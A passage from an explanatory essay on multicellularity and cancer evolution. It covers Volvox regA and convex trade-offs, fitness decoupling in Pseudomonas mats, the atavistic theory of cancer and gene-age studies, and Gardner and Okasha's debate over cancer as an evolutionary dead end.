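A cell in a large colony therefore gives up a lot of swimming before it produces any offspring, which makes the trade-off between swimming and reproduction convex. Michod expects the trade-off to be concave in single-celled species and to become more convex with colony size. But size can't be the only factor, because *Astrephomene* colonies of 32 or 64 cells have two to four sterile cells, while *Eudorina* colonies of the same size normally have none.

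### The *regA* gene

A young *V. carteri* starts as one large reproductive cell, which divides evenly five times. At the sixth division, 16 of the 32 cells split unequally. The larger daughters divide unequally twice more and then stop, while the other cells keep dividing until the embryo has about 2,000 cells. Cells smaller than 8 thousandths of a millimeter then switch on a gene called *regA* and become sterile swimming cells. The 16 large cells become the next generation's reproductive cells.

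The *regA* protein appears to block genes that a cell needs to grow and reproduce. The *Volvox* mutants whose swimming cells turn into reproductive cells lack a working *regA*. Grochau-Wright and colleagues cite newer evidence that the swimming cells still express photosynthetic genes strongly, although biologists long believed that *regA* shut down the building of chloroplasts, where photosynthesis takes place.

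Michod reports the swimming force of such mutants, measured while their cells still had flagella. Each cell contributed 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ dynes, nearly 40 percent less than the 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ in normal colonies, even though the mutant cells had not yet reproduced. This supports the idea of a high initial cost, although the mutant strain may have differed from the normal one in other genes as well.

Michod and Aurora Nedelcu trace the gene's function back to single-celled ancestors. *Chlamydomonas* has a related gene, and a lone cell needs some way to delay reproduction when conditions are poor. If a colony permanently switched on such a gene in some of its cells, this temporary response to stress would become lifelong sterility for those cells. But the ancestor may not have had *regA* itself. *The Gonium pectorale genome demonstrates co-option of cell cycle regulation* reports that the gene cluster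 containing *regA* is missing from both *Chlamydomonas* and *Gonium*, so the cluster probably arose after the *Volvox* lineage split from that of *Gonium*.

### An experiment with a predator

In *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity*, Bernardes, John and colleagues (2021) looked for a convex trade-off in *Chlamydomonas* as it began to form groups. They grew ten strains for six months (roughly 500 generations) with and without rotifers, which are microscopic animals that eat algae. They then isolated clones and measured how fast each grew and how well rotifers grew when feeding on it.

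Forty-nine of the 97 clones that had lived with rotifers grew in groups, compared with 15 of the 112 that had lived without them. Groups evolved in all ten strains with the predator and in four without it. The clones that formed groups were harder to eat but grew more slowly. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* reports a separate experiment in which two of five *Chlamydomonas* populations evolved multicellular forms after about 750 generations with a predator. The strains kept these forms for four years without a predator.

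The evidence on the shape of the trade-off is weaker. Bernardes and colleagues fitted a curve whose exponent is negative when the trade-off is convex, and found exponents of −0.56 ± 0.24 for groups and −0.34 ± 0.10 for single cells. Both trade-offs are convex, but Michod's theory predicts a concave one for single cells. The two ranges also overlap. The curves compare whole clones, whereas the covariance model concerns different cells in the same colony. The experiment shows that predators can favor groups even when grouping reduces growth, but it did not test whether dividing labor would have made those groups fitter.

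### Can the two fitnesses come apart?

None of this shows that fitness moves from cells to groups. Many biologists have considered a transition complete when group fitness rises while cell fitness falls, which they call fitness decoupling. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that this cannot happen if both are measured over the same period in the same environment.

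The proof uses a general model of groups that grow, shrink, die and reproduce, but a simple example shows why the result holds. Suppose colonies contain 1,000 cells on average and the number of colonies doubles every week. As long as the average stays at 1,000, the number of cells must also double every week. The two growth rates could differ permanently only if the average colony size kept increasing or decreasing.

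Cell fitness can seem to fall because biologists count cells in different ways. They can count divisions inside a single group and ignore the births and deaths of groups. They can estimate how cells would do if they never formed groups. Or they can follow all the cells through many generations of groups. Only this last count has to match the fitness of the groups. Bourrat and colleagues accept that counting divisions inside a single group is useful for short-term questions, such as which cancerous lineage will take over a body.

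### Life cycles in *Pseudomonas*

The best-known experimental case of decoupling comes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) describes the life cycle that Katrin Hammerschmidt and others imposed on the bacterium in an experiment published in 2014.

In a still vial of broth, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen. Mutants that overproduce cellulose stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is air. Other mutants then arise inside the mat that make no cellulose, which saves them resources. If enough of these defecting cells accumulate, the mat collapses.

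The experimenters made these defectors the mat's offspring. Each mat had to stay afloat for six days and produce some cellulose-free cells in that time, which the experimenters moved to a fresh vial. Those cells then had three days to produce new mat-formers, one of which founded the next mat. If a lineage failed at any stage, the experimenters replaced it with a surviving one. The mat thus functioned as a soma and the defectors as a germline.

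After ten rounds, the evolved mats left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, but their cells did worse in tests of growth and competition, so the fitness of the mats seemed to have decoupled from that of their cells. Bourrat and colleagues object that the experimenters measured the mats over a full life cycle but the cells over only part of one, because following cells through whole cycles was nearly impossible in practice. They argue that most lineages had traded rapid cell growth for a more persistent mat, which also helped the cells leave more descendants in the long run.

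Two lineages became more persistent without losing cells. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to a genetic switch that relies on a defect in DNA repair. The defect causes frequent errors in a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls cellulose production. Adding or losing a letter turns production off, and a later error can restore it, so the lineage moves reliably between mats and founding cells.

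Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues propagated the most successful lineage for ten more life cycles, alongside a version in which they had repaired the defect. Lineages with the switch died out less often. In wider vials, where mats were more likely to collapse, the version without the switch nearly went extinct and then improved. A switch also evolved through a different DNA-repair gene in a treatment that had started without one.

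Bourrat and colleagues propose trade-off breaking as a better sign of a transition than decoupling. Once cells form groups, common mutations stay within the existing trade-off, improving one trait at the expense of another. Rarer mutations later break the trade-off by improving both. In cyanobacteria, oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so some single-celled species fix nitrogen at night. *Anabaena* photosynthesizes and fixes nitrogen at the same time, in different cells. Trade-offs can also break in other kinds of evolution, so Bourrat and colleagues treat this as a sign of a transition only where groups have already formed.

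This account is closer to Michod's than the argument over words makes it seem. In his convex example, a lone cell with a fecundity of 0.5 has a viability of 0.14, while the half-and-half group has the same fecundity and a viability of 0.51. Michod himself presents the covariance effect as a way for groups to escape the limits on single cells.

### The fitness a cell would have alone

Shelton and Michod accept that cells and groups have the same fitness when the groups are small clones. They reply that in the division-of-labor models, "cell fitness" always meant the fitness a cell would have if it lived alone, which they call counterfactual fitness. They say critics misread Michod as claiming that the actual fitness of cells in a colony falls to zero, though they admit that one of his papers made this misreading easy by leaving out the word "would".

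Counterfactual fitness also helps in measuring group selection. Herds of fast deer may outlive herds of slow deer even if each deer's survival depends only on its own speed. Under Price's equation, this counts as selection between groups, although belonging to a herd doesn't affect survival. Shelton and Michod instead separate the change that would occur among solitary individuals from the change that depends on living in a group. In a real transition, the group-dependent part grows, and cells evolve traits that would harm them if they lived alone.

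Bourrat and colleagues find counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have alone, useful for detecting trade-offs. But they deny that it describes a transfer, since a fitness that no cell actually has cannot be transferred. They also deny that it drives the transition. When yeast evolves to form clusters, its cells become elongated, which lets more of them pack together. Elongated cells would do worse alone, but selection would favor them in clusters even if they did better alone. Counterfactual fitness can even rise late in a transition, when a mutation breaks a trade-off.

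The objection is right that cells don't literally export fitness to the organism, so a cancer cell has no store of exported fitness to reclaim. But specialization under a convex trade-off doesn't depend on the export metaphor, and neither does the observation that specialized cells do badly alone.

### What a cancer cell regains

A cancer cell gains fitness by the first of the three measures, the number of divisions inside one body, but gains little by the other two, because its lineage normally dies with the host and could not live outside one.

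The *regA* mutants come much closer to a true reversal. Their swimming cells turn back into reproductive cells, as the cells of a single-celled ancestor did after a period of swimming. Suppose a group of four has two cells specialized in survival (*v* = 1, *b* = 0) and two in reproduction (*v* = 0, *b* = 1), for a fitness of 0.25. If one survival cell becomes reproductive, *V* falls to 0.25 but *B* rises to 0.75, so fitness falls only to 0.19. If that cell becomes cancerous instead, it contributes to neither the group's survival nor its reproduction. *V* still falls to 0.25, but *B* stays at 0.5, so fitness falls to 0.125, not counting any further damage from the tumor.

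When a *Chlamydomonas* cell divides, it reproduces, because each new cell is a new organism. In an animal, most cells that divide only add to or repair the body they are in. A cancer cell regains the ability to divide freely but not the ability to found an organism. The defecting cells in the *Pseudomonas* experiment could start the next mat, but a tumor cell produces only more tumor cells, even in the cancers that spread from dog to dog.

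## Cancer as a return of ancient cell programs

Tumors in different organs and patients develop much the same abilities, such as invading other tissues, resisting cell death and growing with little oxygen. According to the atavistic theory, tumor cells inherited the genes for these abilities from ancestors that lived before complex animals existed, so they don't have to evolve the abilities within the patient's lifetime. This is the most literal version of the claim that cancer reverses the transition to multicellular life. *Is Cancer Metabolism an Atavism?*, a 2024 review, traces the idea to 1893, but the current debate began with the physicists Davies and Lineweaver.

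### Metazoa 1.0

Davies and Lineweaver (2011), in *Cancer tumors as Metazoa 1.0*, divide the early history of animals into two stages. The first animals, which they call Metazoa 1.0, were loose colonies of cells that stuck together, exchanged chemical signals and divided labor to a moderate degree. By 600 million years ago, Metazoa 2.0 had appeared, with many types of cell and elaborate controls over which genes each cell uses. These controls modified some of the older genes and suppressed others, but many of the suppressed genes stayed in the genome. If damage disables the newer controls, a cell falls back on this older "toolkit", much as a damaged computer starts up in Safe Mode.

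Davies and Lineweaver compare cancer to hens that grow teeth and whales that grow hind legs, traits their ancestors lost about 60 million years ago. They propose that cancer reactivates a cellular toolkit that is at least 600 million years old.

They offer the theory as an alternative to the view that a tumor is a population of selfish cells evolving by mutation and selection, although the philosopher Samir Okasha has since used atavism to defend that view. They point out that tumor cells cooperate, for example in growing a shared blood supply, as members of a colony might. Tumor cells also acquire many useful abilities within a few years, even though most random mutations are harmful, and cells with badly scrambled chromosomes often survive. On the atavistic theory, mutations only uncover abilities that were already present but inactive.

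Davies and Lineweaver think the spread of tumors is also hard to explain by selection. Few of the cells that leave a tumor settle elsewhere, so a lineage that sheds cells should lose ground to its neighbors in the original tumor. If cells inherit the ability to spread as part of a package of traits, that ability doesn't have to give the lineage an advantage of its own.

The number of cells in a tumor weakens the argument from luck. Davies and Lineweaver themselves say that most severe mutations probably kill the cell, and that nobody notices the dead ones. They also estimate that a tumor has about a billion cells by the time it is noticed. At the rate Michod used, one mutation per million divisions, making a billion cells would also produce about a thousand new mutants of any given gene. Most of these mutants can be useless or dead without slowing the tumor.

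### Predictions and revisions

Davies and Lineweaver predicted that many of the genes that malfunction in cancer would date from the transition between the two kinds of animal, 1.3 billion to 600 million years ago. They also expected animals with few cell types to get simpler cancers. *Trichoplax*, a tiny flat sea animal, has five cell types, while vertebrates have about 225. Because the toolkit is finite, a tumor's options should also be limited, which would make cancer more predictable than open-ended evolution.

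Their boldest prediction is that newer controls should fail before older ones as a tumor progresses, so that the disease runs through evolutionary history backwards. They reason that older genes tend to do more basic jobs, so a cell that loses one is more likely to die. But that would produce the same order even if a tumor were just a line of damaged cells, because the survivors would be the ones whose essential genes still worked. Finding the reverse order would therefore not show that cells store an ancient program.

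Early versions of the theory were strongly deterministic. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu (2024), in *Critically assessing atavism, an evolution-centered and deterministic hypothesis on cancer*, quote Davies and David Agus comparing cancer to a genie that follows its own agenda once the bottle breaks. In 2021, Lineweaver, Bussey and colleagues replaced the single switch with a series of reversions in *Cancer progression as a sequence of atavistic reversions*. They also drew predictions from three other evolutionary events: the origin of cells with nuclei, the use of oxygen to produce energy, and the origin of the adaptive immune system. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu observe that the word "program" does not appear in the 2021 paper.

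The revised version better accommodates traits such as an unstable genome, which are common in cancer but not universal. However, it loses the original theory's main attraction, which was that a single event could explain why the abilities appear together.

The prediction about gene ages changed as well. In ASU News' *Challenging the standard model of cancer* (2021), Davies says that the genes needed for cancer's abilities should be mostly ancient. The 2011 prediction was about genes whose failure causes cancer, and the newer one is about genes that a tumor uses, so both could be true. But the newer prediction is a weak test of the theory because, as *Evolutionary Transcriptomics of Cancer Development* (2025) notes, genes for fundamental processes often turn out to be ancient. Any theory in which tumor cells grow and divide quickly would predict that they rely on old genes.

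### How biologists date a gene

Most tests of the theory use phylostratigraphy, which dates a gene by its distribution across living species. Researchers take the protein that a human gene encodes, search for similar sequences in the genomes of other species, and find the most distant relative with a match. The gene must be at least as old as the last ancestor that humans share with that relative. A gene with a match in fungi but in nothing more distant would date from about 1.3 billion years ago, when the animal and fungal lineages separated.

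The method can make genes look younger than they are. If only one species from an early branch has a sequenced genome and that species has lost the gene, the search misses it. The search can also miss a match if the sequence has changed beyond recognition, which is more likely for short proteins and for those that evolve quickly. In *Phylostratigraphic tracking of cancer genes*, Domazet-Lošo and Tautz (2010) accept that their dates contain errors but expect the errors to add noise without favoring any era. Moyers and Zhang (2015) dispute this, arguing that bias in the method creates spurious patterns.

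The result also depends on whether researchers date whole proteins or their functional parts, called domains, because a new protein can consist entirely of old domains. Domazet-Lošo and Tautz dated domains and found that few cancer-related ones arose after the first vertebrates. *Oncogenes, tumor suppressor and differentiation genes represent the oldest human gene classes*, a 2019 study, dated whole proteins and found that the number of cancer genes kept growing considerably after that point.

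Even when a gene is dated correctly, it may have taken on its present job after it first appeared. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu cite an experiment with *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, and its colonial relative *Gonium*. Both have *Rb*, a gene that helps control cell division. When researchers replaced the *Chlamydomonas* version with the one from *Gonium*, the single cells began forming colonies. A gene that phylostratigraphy labels "unicellular" may therefore help hold a multicellular body together.

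### The ages of cancer genes

Domazet-Lošo and Tautz estimated when the human genes in four published lists of cancer genes arose. The longest list was almost five times the length of the shortest. In all four lists, cancer genes were most overrepresented among genes that arose with the first cells and among those that arose with the first animals.

The two peaks correspond to two kinds of cancer gene. The 224 "caretaker" genes, which keep the genome stable, peaked only at the origin of cells. The 900 "gatekeeper" genes, which control how cells grow, specialize and die, peaked only at the origin of animals. This is good evidence that many of the body's controls on cell growth arose with animal multicellularity, but not that an older program lies underneath them.

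The study also raises a problem for the predicted order. Many biologists think that caretaker mutations come before gatekeeper mutations as a tumor develops, though others dispute this. If caretaker mutations do come first, then older controls fail first, because caretakers are the older group. Davies and Lineweaver cite the study in support of their theory without discussing this conflict.

In *Phenotype divergence and cooperation in isogenic multicellularity and in cancer*, Alvarez and Clairambault (2024) favor the atavistic theory and propose that genes for the cell cycle evolved first, then genes for specialization, then genes that regulate other genes more finely. They report that acute myeloid leukemia progresses through these groups in reverse order.

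In *Ancient genes establish stress-induced mutation as a hallmark of cancer*, Cisneros, Bussey and colleagues (2017), including Davies and Lineweaver, tested two predictions about gene age using 764 tumor genomes from at least seven tissues. As they had predicted, tumor mutations were more common in young genes, after adjusting for gene length. Normal samples from 129 people showed the same tendency, though less strongly.

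They also predicted that the genes that cause cancer when mutated would be young, but the ages of 458 such genes did not differ significantly overall from those of all human genes. Differences appeared only within particular age bands. In the table, a value of 1 means that an age band contains the same share of the listed genes as of all human genes.

| Estimated age of gene | Cancer genes | Genes behind inherited single-gene disorders |
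|---|---|---|
| Under 500 million years | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 500 million to 1 billion years | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 to 1.5 billion years | 1.31 | 0.91 |

The excess of genes from the period when animals arose is identical in the two lists, so it is probably a feature of disease genes in general. Domazet-Lošo and Tautz had likewise found that cancer genes and other disease genes have similar histories, although the lists overlap by only 10 to 15 percent. Only the excess of genes between 1 and 1.5 billion years old seems specific to cancer.

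Cisneros and colleagues responded by suggesting that cancer cells revert to a stress response that bacteria use to mutate faster. Many of the oldest cancer genes repair DNA, and they belong to the same pathways as human relatives of the genes bacteria use in this response. In bacteria, the response leaves clusters of mutations around breaks in the DNA. The team found mutation clusters in 87 percent of the tumors, but also in every normal sample. They take this to mean that the germline still uses the mechanism. That is plausible, but if so, a cluster in a tumor is not by itself a sign that a dormant mechanism has been reactivated.

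### Which genes tumors use

The atavistic theory is mainly about which genes tumors switch on, whereas gene lists show which genes can cause cancer. *Evolution of oncogenic signatures of mutation hotspots in tyrosine kinases* describes early work on this by Chen and colleagues, who in 2015 compared gene activity at successive stages of a transplanted tumor. Activity shifted from a multicellular toward a unicellular pattern, and they saw the same shift in a range of other tumor samples.

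Trigos, Pearson and colleagues (2017), in *Altered interactions between unicellular and multicellular genes drive hallmarks of transformation*, studied 3,473 tumors and 386 normal samples. These covered two types of lung cancer and cancers of the breast, prostate, liver, colon and stomach. The researchers sorted 17,318 human genes into 16 age groups, numbered from 1 for the oldest, and calculated an index for each sample:

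index = Σ (age group × activity) / Σ activity

A lower index means older genes account for more of the activity. In all seven cancers, tumors had a lower index than normal tissue. Among prostate tumors, the index was lower in those with less specialized cells, and it correlated negatively with a marker of cell division (−0.54).

The index cannot show whether the balance shifted because a cell switched on an old program or because its newer genes became less active. Suppose a cell uses one gene from group 1 and one from group 5, each with an activity of 50, which gives an index of 3. The index falls to 2.33 if the older gene's activity doubles, and also if the newer gene's activity halves instead.

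Trigos and colleagues therefore needed other evidence for their view that cancer involves more than passive loss. Tumors turned up 55 percent of the stress responses that humans share with single-celled species and turned down 69 percent of those found only in multicellular ones. They also turned down many ancient processes, especially in metabolism, which suggests that the increased activity of old genes is selective. Stem cells, which also divide and are unspecialized, did not show the same pattern.

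This is a reasonable argument against passive loss, but it doesn't establish a stored program. Cells that happen to boost a useful old process will outgrow cells that boost a useless one, so ordinary selection among damaged cells could produce the same selectivity. Trigos and colleagues themselves describe the changes as driven by selection. Capp and Thomas (2020), in *A Similar Speciation Process Relying on Cellular Stochasticity*, also seek an explanation beyond a reactivated program for why cancer cells resemble microbes, and emphasize random variation among cells.

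Trigos, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic mutations in early metazoan genes disrupt regulatory links*, studied the connections between old and new genes using data from about 10,000 patients with 30 types of tumor. Genes that arose in early animals make up 46 percent of the genes the team dated but 65 percent of the "master regulators", which control at least ten other genes. Mutations that recurred across patients were concentrated in these early-animal genes. More than 85 percent of the regulators with recurrent point mutations (changes to one or a few DNA letters) control a mixture of unicellular and early-animal genes. Mutations in tumors thus tend to damage the links through which newer genes control older ones.

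Trigos, Bongiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Disruption of metazoan gene regulatory networks in cancer*, extended the work to 31 tumor types. They grouped genes into modules whose activity rises and falls together. Modules that mixed old and new genes made up 66 percent of modules in tumors and 41 percent in normal tissue (odds ratio 2.88). The mixed modules also differed most from those in normal tissue, and the differences grew as tumors became more advanced. In prostate cancer, 23 percent of modules in low-grade tumors differed moderately or strongly from those in normal tissue, and 76 percent of modules in high-grade tumors differed that much from those in low-grade tumors.

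These results fit poorly with the simple return of a single-celled program, since a single-celled ancestor lacked the animal genes in the new modules. Some modules may group old genes that become more active with newer genes that become less active, so being in the same module does not always mean that the genes work together. Still, the largest changes are new relationships between old and new genes, while modules made mostly of old genes change less.

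*Systemic Alterations of Cancer Cells and Their Boost by Polyploidization* (2023) reports that the older a gene is, the more its activity rises in cancer, in a smooth gradient that is steeper in invasive cells. This pattern fits a series of reversions better than a return to one ancestral stage such as Metazoa 1.0, but a general increase in basic cell processes might produce much the same pattern.

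### Why would the program survive?

The most serious objection to the idea of a stored program is that unused genes decay. Once a gene stops affecting reproduction, natural selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu point to cavefish that lost their eyes and to bacteria that lost social behaviors in laboratory cultures where those behaviors were useless. A program that runs only in cancer would be even harder to preserve, because it doesn't benefit the patient, and the cells that run it normally die with the patient.

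Defenders such as Lineweaver and colleagues reply that the body kept these abilities because embryos, healing wounds and ordinary tissue maintenance still need them. Cisneros and colleagues similarly think the bacterial stress response was kept because the germline and the immune system use it to create diversity. Alvarez and Clairambault think the ancient material is in the animal's body plan, which every embryo has to follow.

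This answers the objection about decay but raises another. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu ask what is atavistic about a tumor that uses these genes if healthy bodies use them all the time. A defender could reply that an ancestral trait can disappear while its genes survive in other roles, which may be how hens kept the ability to grow teeth. Cancer would then bring back an ancient combination of gene activities, even if the individual genes had never been silent. This position is coherent, but it requires evidence that the combination once existed and that it returns as a unit.

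It would also help to know which organism the combination came from. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu note that different authors have compared the program to a bacterial stress response and traced it to an early animal colony, a single-celled relative of animals, and possibly a ciliate. Each of these would predict a different set of genes. They add that single-celled organisms under stress usually stop dividing, which makes them a strange model for a tumor, whose cells keep dividing.

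They also object that nematode worms, whose body cells do not divide in adulthood, do not get cancer. If the program first let a cell survive and then let it multiply, nematodes should get cancer too. This objection is less decisive, since damage that could trigger the program might build up mainly when cells divide.

Alvarez and Clairambault concede that the evidence is too thin to convince most biologists and that the theory does not explain how cancer begins. They compare its reception to the early skepticism about continental drift. The theory still has supporters. *The "Selfish Cell"*, a review of cell metabolism, presents the studies by Trigos and colleagues as evidence that newer genes act as a "brake" on older processes. This metaphor fits the rival explanation equally well, because cells that lose a brake could grow uncontrollably without following a stored program.

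### Telling a program from broken controls

In both explanations, newer controls fail and older processes become more active. *How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer*, a 2018 review, defines the atavism hypothesis as the failure of controls followed by the reactivation of primitive programs. The explanations differ on whether the old processes return together, as a coordinated set. More measurements of gene age in tumors are unlikely to settle this, because both explanations predict the same overall shift.

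Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu propose a direct test of the original theory. Researchers would identify the program's key genes, remove them and see whether cancer, or at least some of its abilities, disappears. They would also check whether those genes are silent throughout normal life, including in the embryo. Such genes should be easy to find in large public collections of tumor data if tumors specifically reactivate them.

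That test would not rule out the weaker version, in which the genes have other uses and only their combination is ancient. To test this version, researchers could disable a single suspected switch in healthy cells and observe them before selection has time to act. If invasion, resistance to cell death and low-oxygen metabolism appeared together in cells from several tissues, that would favor a stored program. If each ability appeared only when its own control broke, a stored program would not be needed to explain them. Restoring the switch should shut down the whole set if it is a stored program, but only one part if the abilities are controlled separately.

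The old genes should also show the same pattern of activity as in living relatives of a plausible ancestor. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, sometimes form colonies and would be a natural comparison. The genes would have to respond to one another in cancer cells as they do in choanoflagellates, and the match would have to be closer than it is for healthy human cells that divide equally fast. Finding the same genes active would not be enough, because nearly all cells use genes for division and metabolism.

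*Evolutionary reversion in tumorigenesis* (Nagahata and Kawamoto, 2023) reports that leukemia cells with faulty polycomb proteins, which normally keep many genes switched off, resemble single-celled organisms in their overall gene activity. One broken control system can apparently move a cell a long way toward a unicellular pattern. But polycomb proteins silence many genes at once, so their failure would release many old processes together even if those processes had never formed a program.

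## Cancer as an evolutionary dead end

Tumor cells nearly always die with the patient, whether they are selfish mutants or are running ancient programs. Some evolutionary biologists therefore deny that cancer is a conflict between cells and organisms, since tumor cells that succeed inside the body gain nothing in the long run. Andy Gardner, who has made this argument most precisely, illustrates it with a joke by the comedian Norm Macdonald, who called death from cancer a draw rather than a loss because the cancer dies at the same moment as the patient.

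### Reproductive value

The argument depends on reproductive value, the share of genes in the distant future population expected to come from a given class of cells or organisms. The concept goes back to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Ten offspring that will probably breed have a higher reproductive value than ten that will probably starve, even if both sets carry the same genes.

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, sorts individuals into classes that differ for reasons other than their genes, such as age, sex or caste. He measures selection separately in each class, then adds up the results, weighting each class by its reproductive value. Without this sorting, a useless gene that happened to be common among well-fed animals would look as if selection favored it.

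For cancer, the classes are the germline and the soma. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, gives the soma a reproductive value of *ε* and the germline the rest, 1 − *ε*. The total effect of selection on a gene's frequency is then

Δ = (1 − *ε*)(*B*₁ + *W*₁) + *ε*(*B*₂ + *W*₂)

*B*₁ and *W*₁ describe selection on germline cells, and *B*₂ and *W*₂ describe selection on somatic cells. Each *B* is the covariance across organisms between the gene's frequency in an organism's cells of that class and the average number of descendants those cells leave. Each *W* is the corresponding covariance among the cells within one organism, averaged over all organisms. A growing tumor makes *W*₂ positive.

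Suppose 1 percent of animals inherit a gene variant that makes cells divide faster, and these animals leave half as many offspring as the others. If germline cells within an animal don't compete (they sometimes do, as when certain mutations spread in the testis), selection lowers the variant's frequency in the germline by about 0.005.

Suppose also that new mutations have put the fast version into 10 percent of all somatic cells, and that these cells leave three descendants for every one that a normal cell leaves. The average somatic cell then leaves 1.2 descendants, so the relative fitness of the fast cells is 3 / 1.2, or 2.5. Selection in the soma is 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.1, or +0.15. That is thirty times as strong as selection in the germline, and in the opposite direction. The total depends on the soma's reproductive value:

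| Soma's reproductive value (*ε*) | Germline part | Somatic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.0025 | +0.075 | +0.0725 |
| 10% | −0.0045 | +0.015 | +0.0105 |
| 1% | −0.00495 | +0.0015 | −0.00345 |
| one in a million | −0.005 | +0.00000015 | −0.005 |

The fast version gains overall only if the soma's share is above about 3.2 percent. Plants that often grow from broken pieces might have a share that large. In an animal that sets its germline apart, the share is so close to zero that even this implausibly large advantage among somatic cells adds almost nothing to the total.

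The biologist Charles Goodnight objected that cancer cells multiply and pass on their traits, so their spread is selection within the organism. He thought Gardner had missed this by assigning fitness only to whole organisms. In *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner replies that the result is the same if only cells have reproductive value. Germline cells then have all of it, because the other cell lineages end when the body dies.

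In Gardner's account, cancer can still affect evolution. Tumors reduce their hosts' reproduction, which makes *B*₁ negative for any gene that promotes them and positive for any gene that prevents them. Defenses against cancer can therefore evolve like defenses against any other cause of early death, without a second level of selection opposing them.

### What a dead end rules out

Max Shpak and Jie Lu made a similar case in 2016. According to Okasha's *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2024), they and Gardner deny that cancer cells are cheats and think it is misleading to compare the body's defenses against cancer with the ways social groups enforce cooperation.

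The body's defenses against cancer can improve over many generations, but tumors can't, because a tumor that has evolved a way past the immune system leaves no descendants in the next patient. That patient's tumor must evolve its own way past from scratch. Egg-laying worker bees, by contrast, have sons that can mate, so a tendency to lay eggs can spread through the population, and so can a tendency among other workers to remove those eggs. Each side can evolve in response to the other for as long as the species lasts.

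Howe and colleagues call cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats and liken them to mutant viruses that thrive in one host but cannot infect another. They expect selection within a tumor to produce only simple adaptations, such as a greater tendency to spread, and nothing as complex as an eye. One reason is that the selection lasts only as long as the patient lives. Conditions also vary so much across a tumor, and change so fast, that cells have no stable environment to adapt to. And a useful mutation normally stays in the body where it arose, so it can't sweep through the population.

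On this account, cancers arise where the body's defenses are weakest. Those defenses have adapted over many generations to how likely different tumors are, how much harm they do, and how much energy preventing them takes from growth and reproduction. Because tumors reflect the gaps in these defenses, they can look well designed without a long history of selection for being tumors, though simple adaptations are enough to kill a patient.

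Laplane and colleagues describe cancer in terms of multilevel selection, but they accept that it is usually an evolutionary dead end. They say that two levels of selection interact only if the results of both reach the next generation. Cancer cells usually aren't passed on, so selection among organisms alone determines how susceptible a species is to cancer. They therefore treat selection on cells and selection on organisms as independent when explaining susceptibility.

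### The Gardner–Okasha letters

Okasha found the dead-end argument "powerful but not decisive". Gardner answered his objections in the August 2024 letter that contains the equation, and Okasha's reply appeared eleven days later.

Part of their dispute is about words. Okasha objected that some kinds of multilevel selection don't involve genes, so a theory about genes is a doubtful basis for deciding whether cancer counts as multilevel selection. Gardner replied that he had excluded cancer only in the strict sense of his own theory. Okasha took this to imply that cancer might still count in other senses, in which case they disagree only about how to use the term.

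They also disagreed about the clonal evolution model, the standard view that tumors develop through competition between variant cell lineages. Okasha argued that Gardner's reasoning would invalidate this model. Gardner replied that it would not, because competition between the lineages still has a selection covariance, even if that covariance adds nothing to the total for the species. Okasha countered that this contradicts Gardner's 2015 claim that the spread of cancerous tissue "cannot correspond to selection in the strict sense".

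The quotation is accurate, and Gardner's position did change, but in 2015, not 2024. By the time he replied to Goodnight, he was making the narrower claim that the spread of cancer cells can't be part of *multilevel* selection in the strict sense. Only the narrower claim follows from the equation, in which *W*₂ can be large while its weight is close to zero.

Okasha's remaining objection was a comparison with species. Most species die out without giving rise to new ones, so almost every organism belongs to a lineage that will eventually end. It would be absurd to conclude that natural selection doesn't happen within those species. Gardner agreed that it does, but said it has no effect on the long-term trend across a larger group of species. The comparison undermines the broad claim of early 2015 but not the narrower one. It also shows how much the argument depends on the time scale, since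 reproductive value excludes anything that doesn't last, including all the cancers that oncologists treat.

For Okasha, the substantive question is whether two levels of selection contribute to one evolutionary change or to two. Michod's model describes one change, because selection among cells and selection among organisms both alter the frequency of the same gene in the next generation.

In cancer, the mix of cells inside a patient changes, while the frequency of protective genes in the species changes over thousands of generations. The two processes affect each other, because inherited defenses determine which tumors can grow, and tumors determine which defenses are worth having. But they do not both contribute to change in a single frequency. Okasha explicitly classes cancer with such interacting processes, so he and Gardner agree about the biology. They haven't settled whether two separate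 processes can still amount to a conflict.

### Can history rescue the idea of conflict?

Okasha's main argument for keeping the idea of conflict is historical, and Gardner's letter does not address it. Okasha thinks that if either Buss's theory of the origin of multicellularity or the atavistic theory of cancer is true, there is a sound reason to describe cancer as multilevel selection even though its cells leave no descendants.

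In the early bodies that Buss described, any cell lineage could still found the next generation. Cells therefore had reproductive value, and selection among cells and selection among bodies both contributed to the same evolutionary change. A tumor today would then be a failure of restraints that evolved because of conflict between cells and bodies, even though escaping those restraints does not help the tumor's cells contribute to the next generation.

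According to the atavistic theory, tumor cells run programs that evolved when cells reproduced alone. If so, selection on individual cells shaped those programs at a time when a cell's lineage could continue indefinitely. The body's defenses against tumors would instead be a product of selection on multicellular organisms.

Both premises are open to doubt. The first animal bodies were probably small clones with very few mutant cells, so there would have been little competition between the cell lineages Buss describes. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu dispute that tumors reactivate a stored program. But Okasha needs only one of the premises to be true, and a weaker version of Buss's would keep its main point. If some ancestors of modern animals grew large before they evolved a separate germline, mutant lineages in their bodies could have reached the next generation, and the conflict would have occurred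 later than Buss supposed.

Even if the premise were true, it would only be about where the defenses, or the tumor's abilities, came from, and wouldn't mean that a tumor has an evolutionary future. Okasha's argument can justify calling cancer a conflict, but it would still be wrong to predict from that word that tumors will get better at beating our defenses over the generations.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

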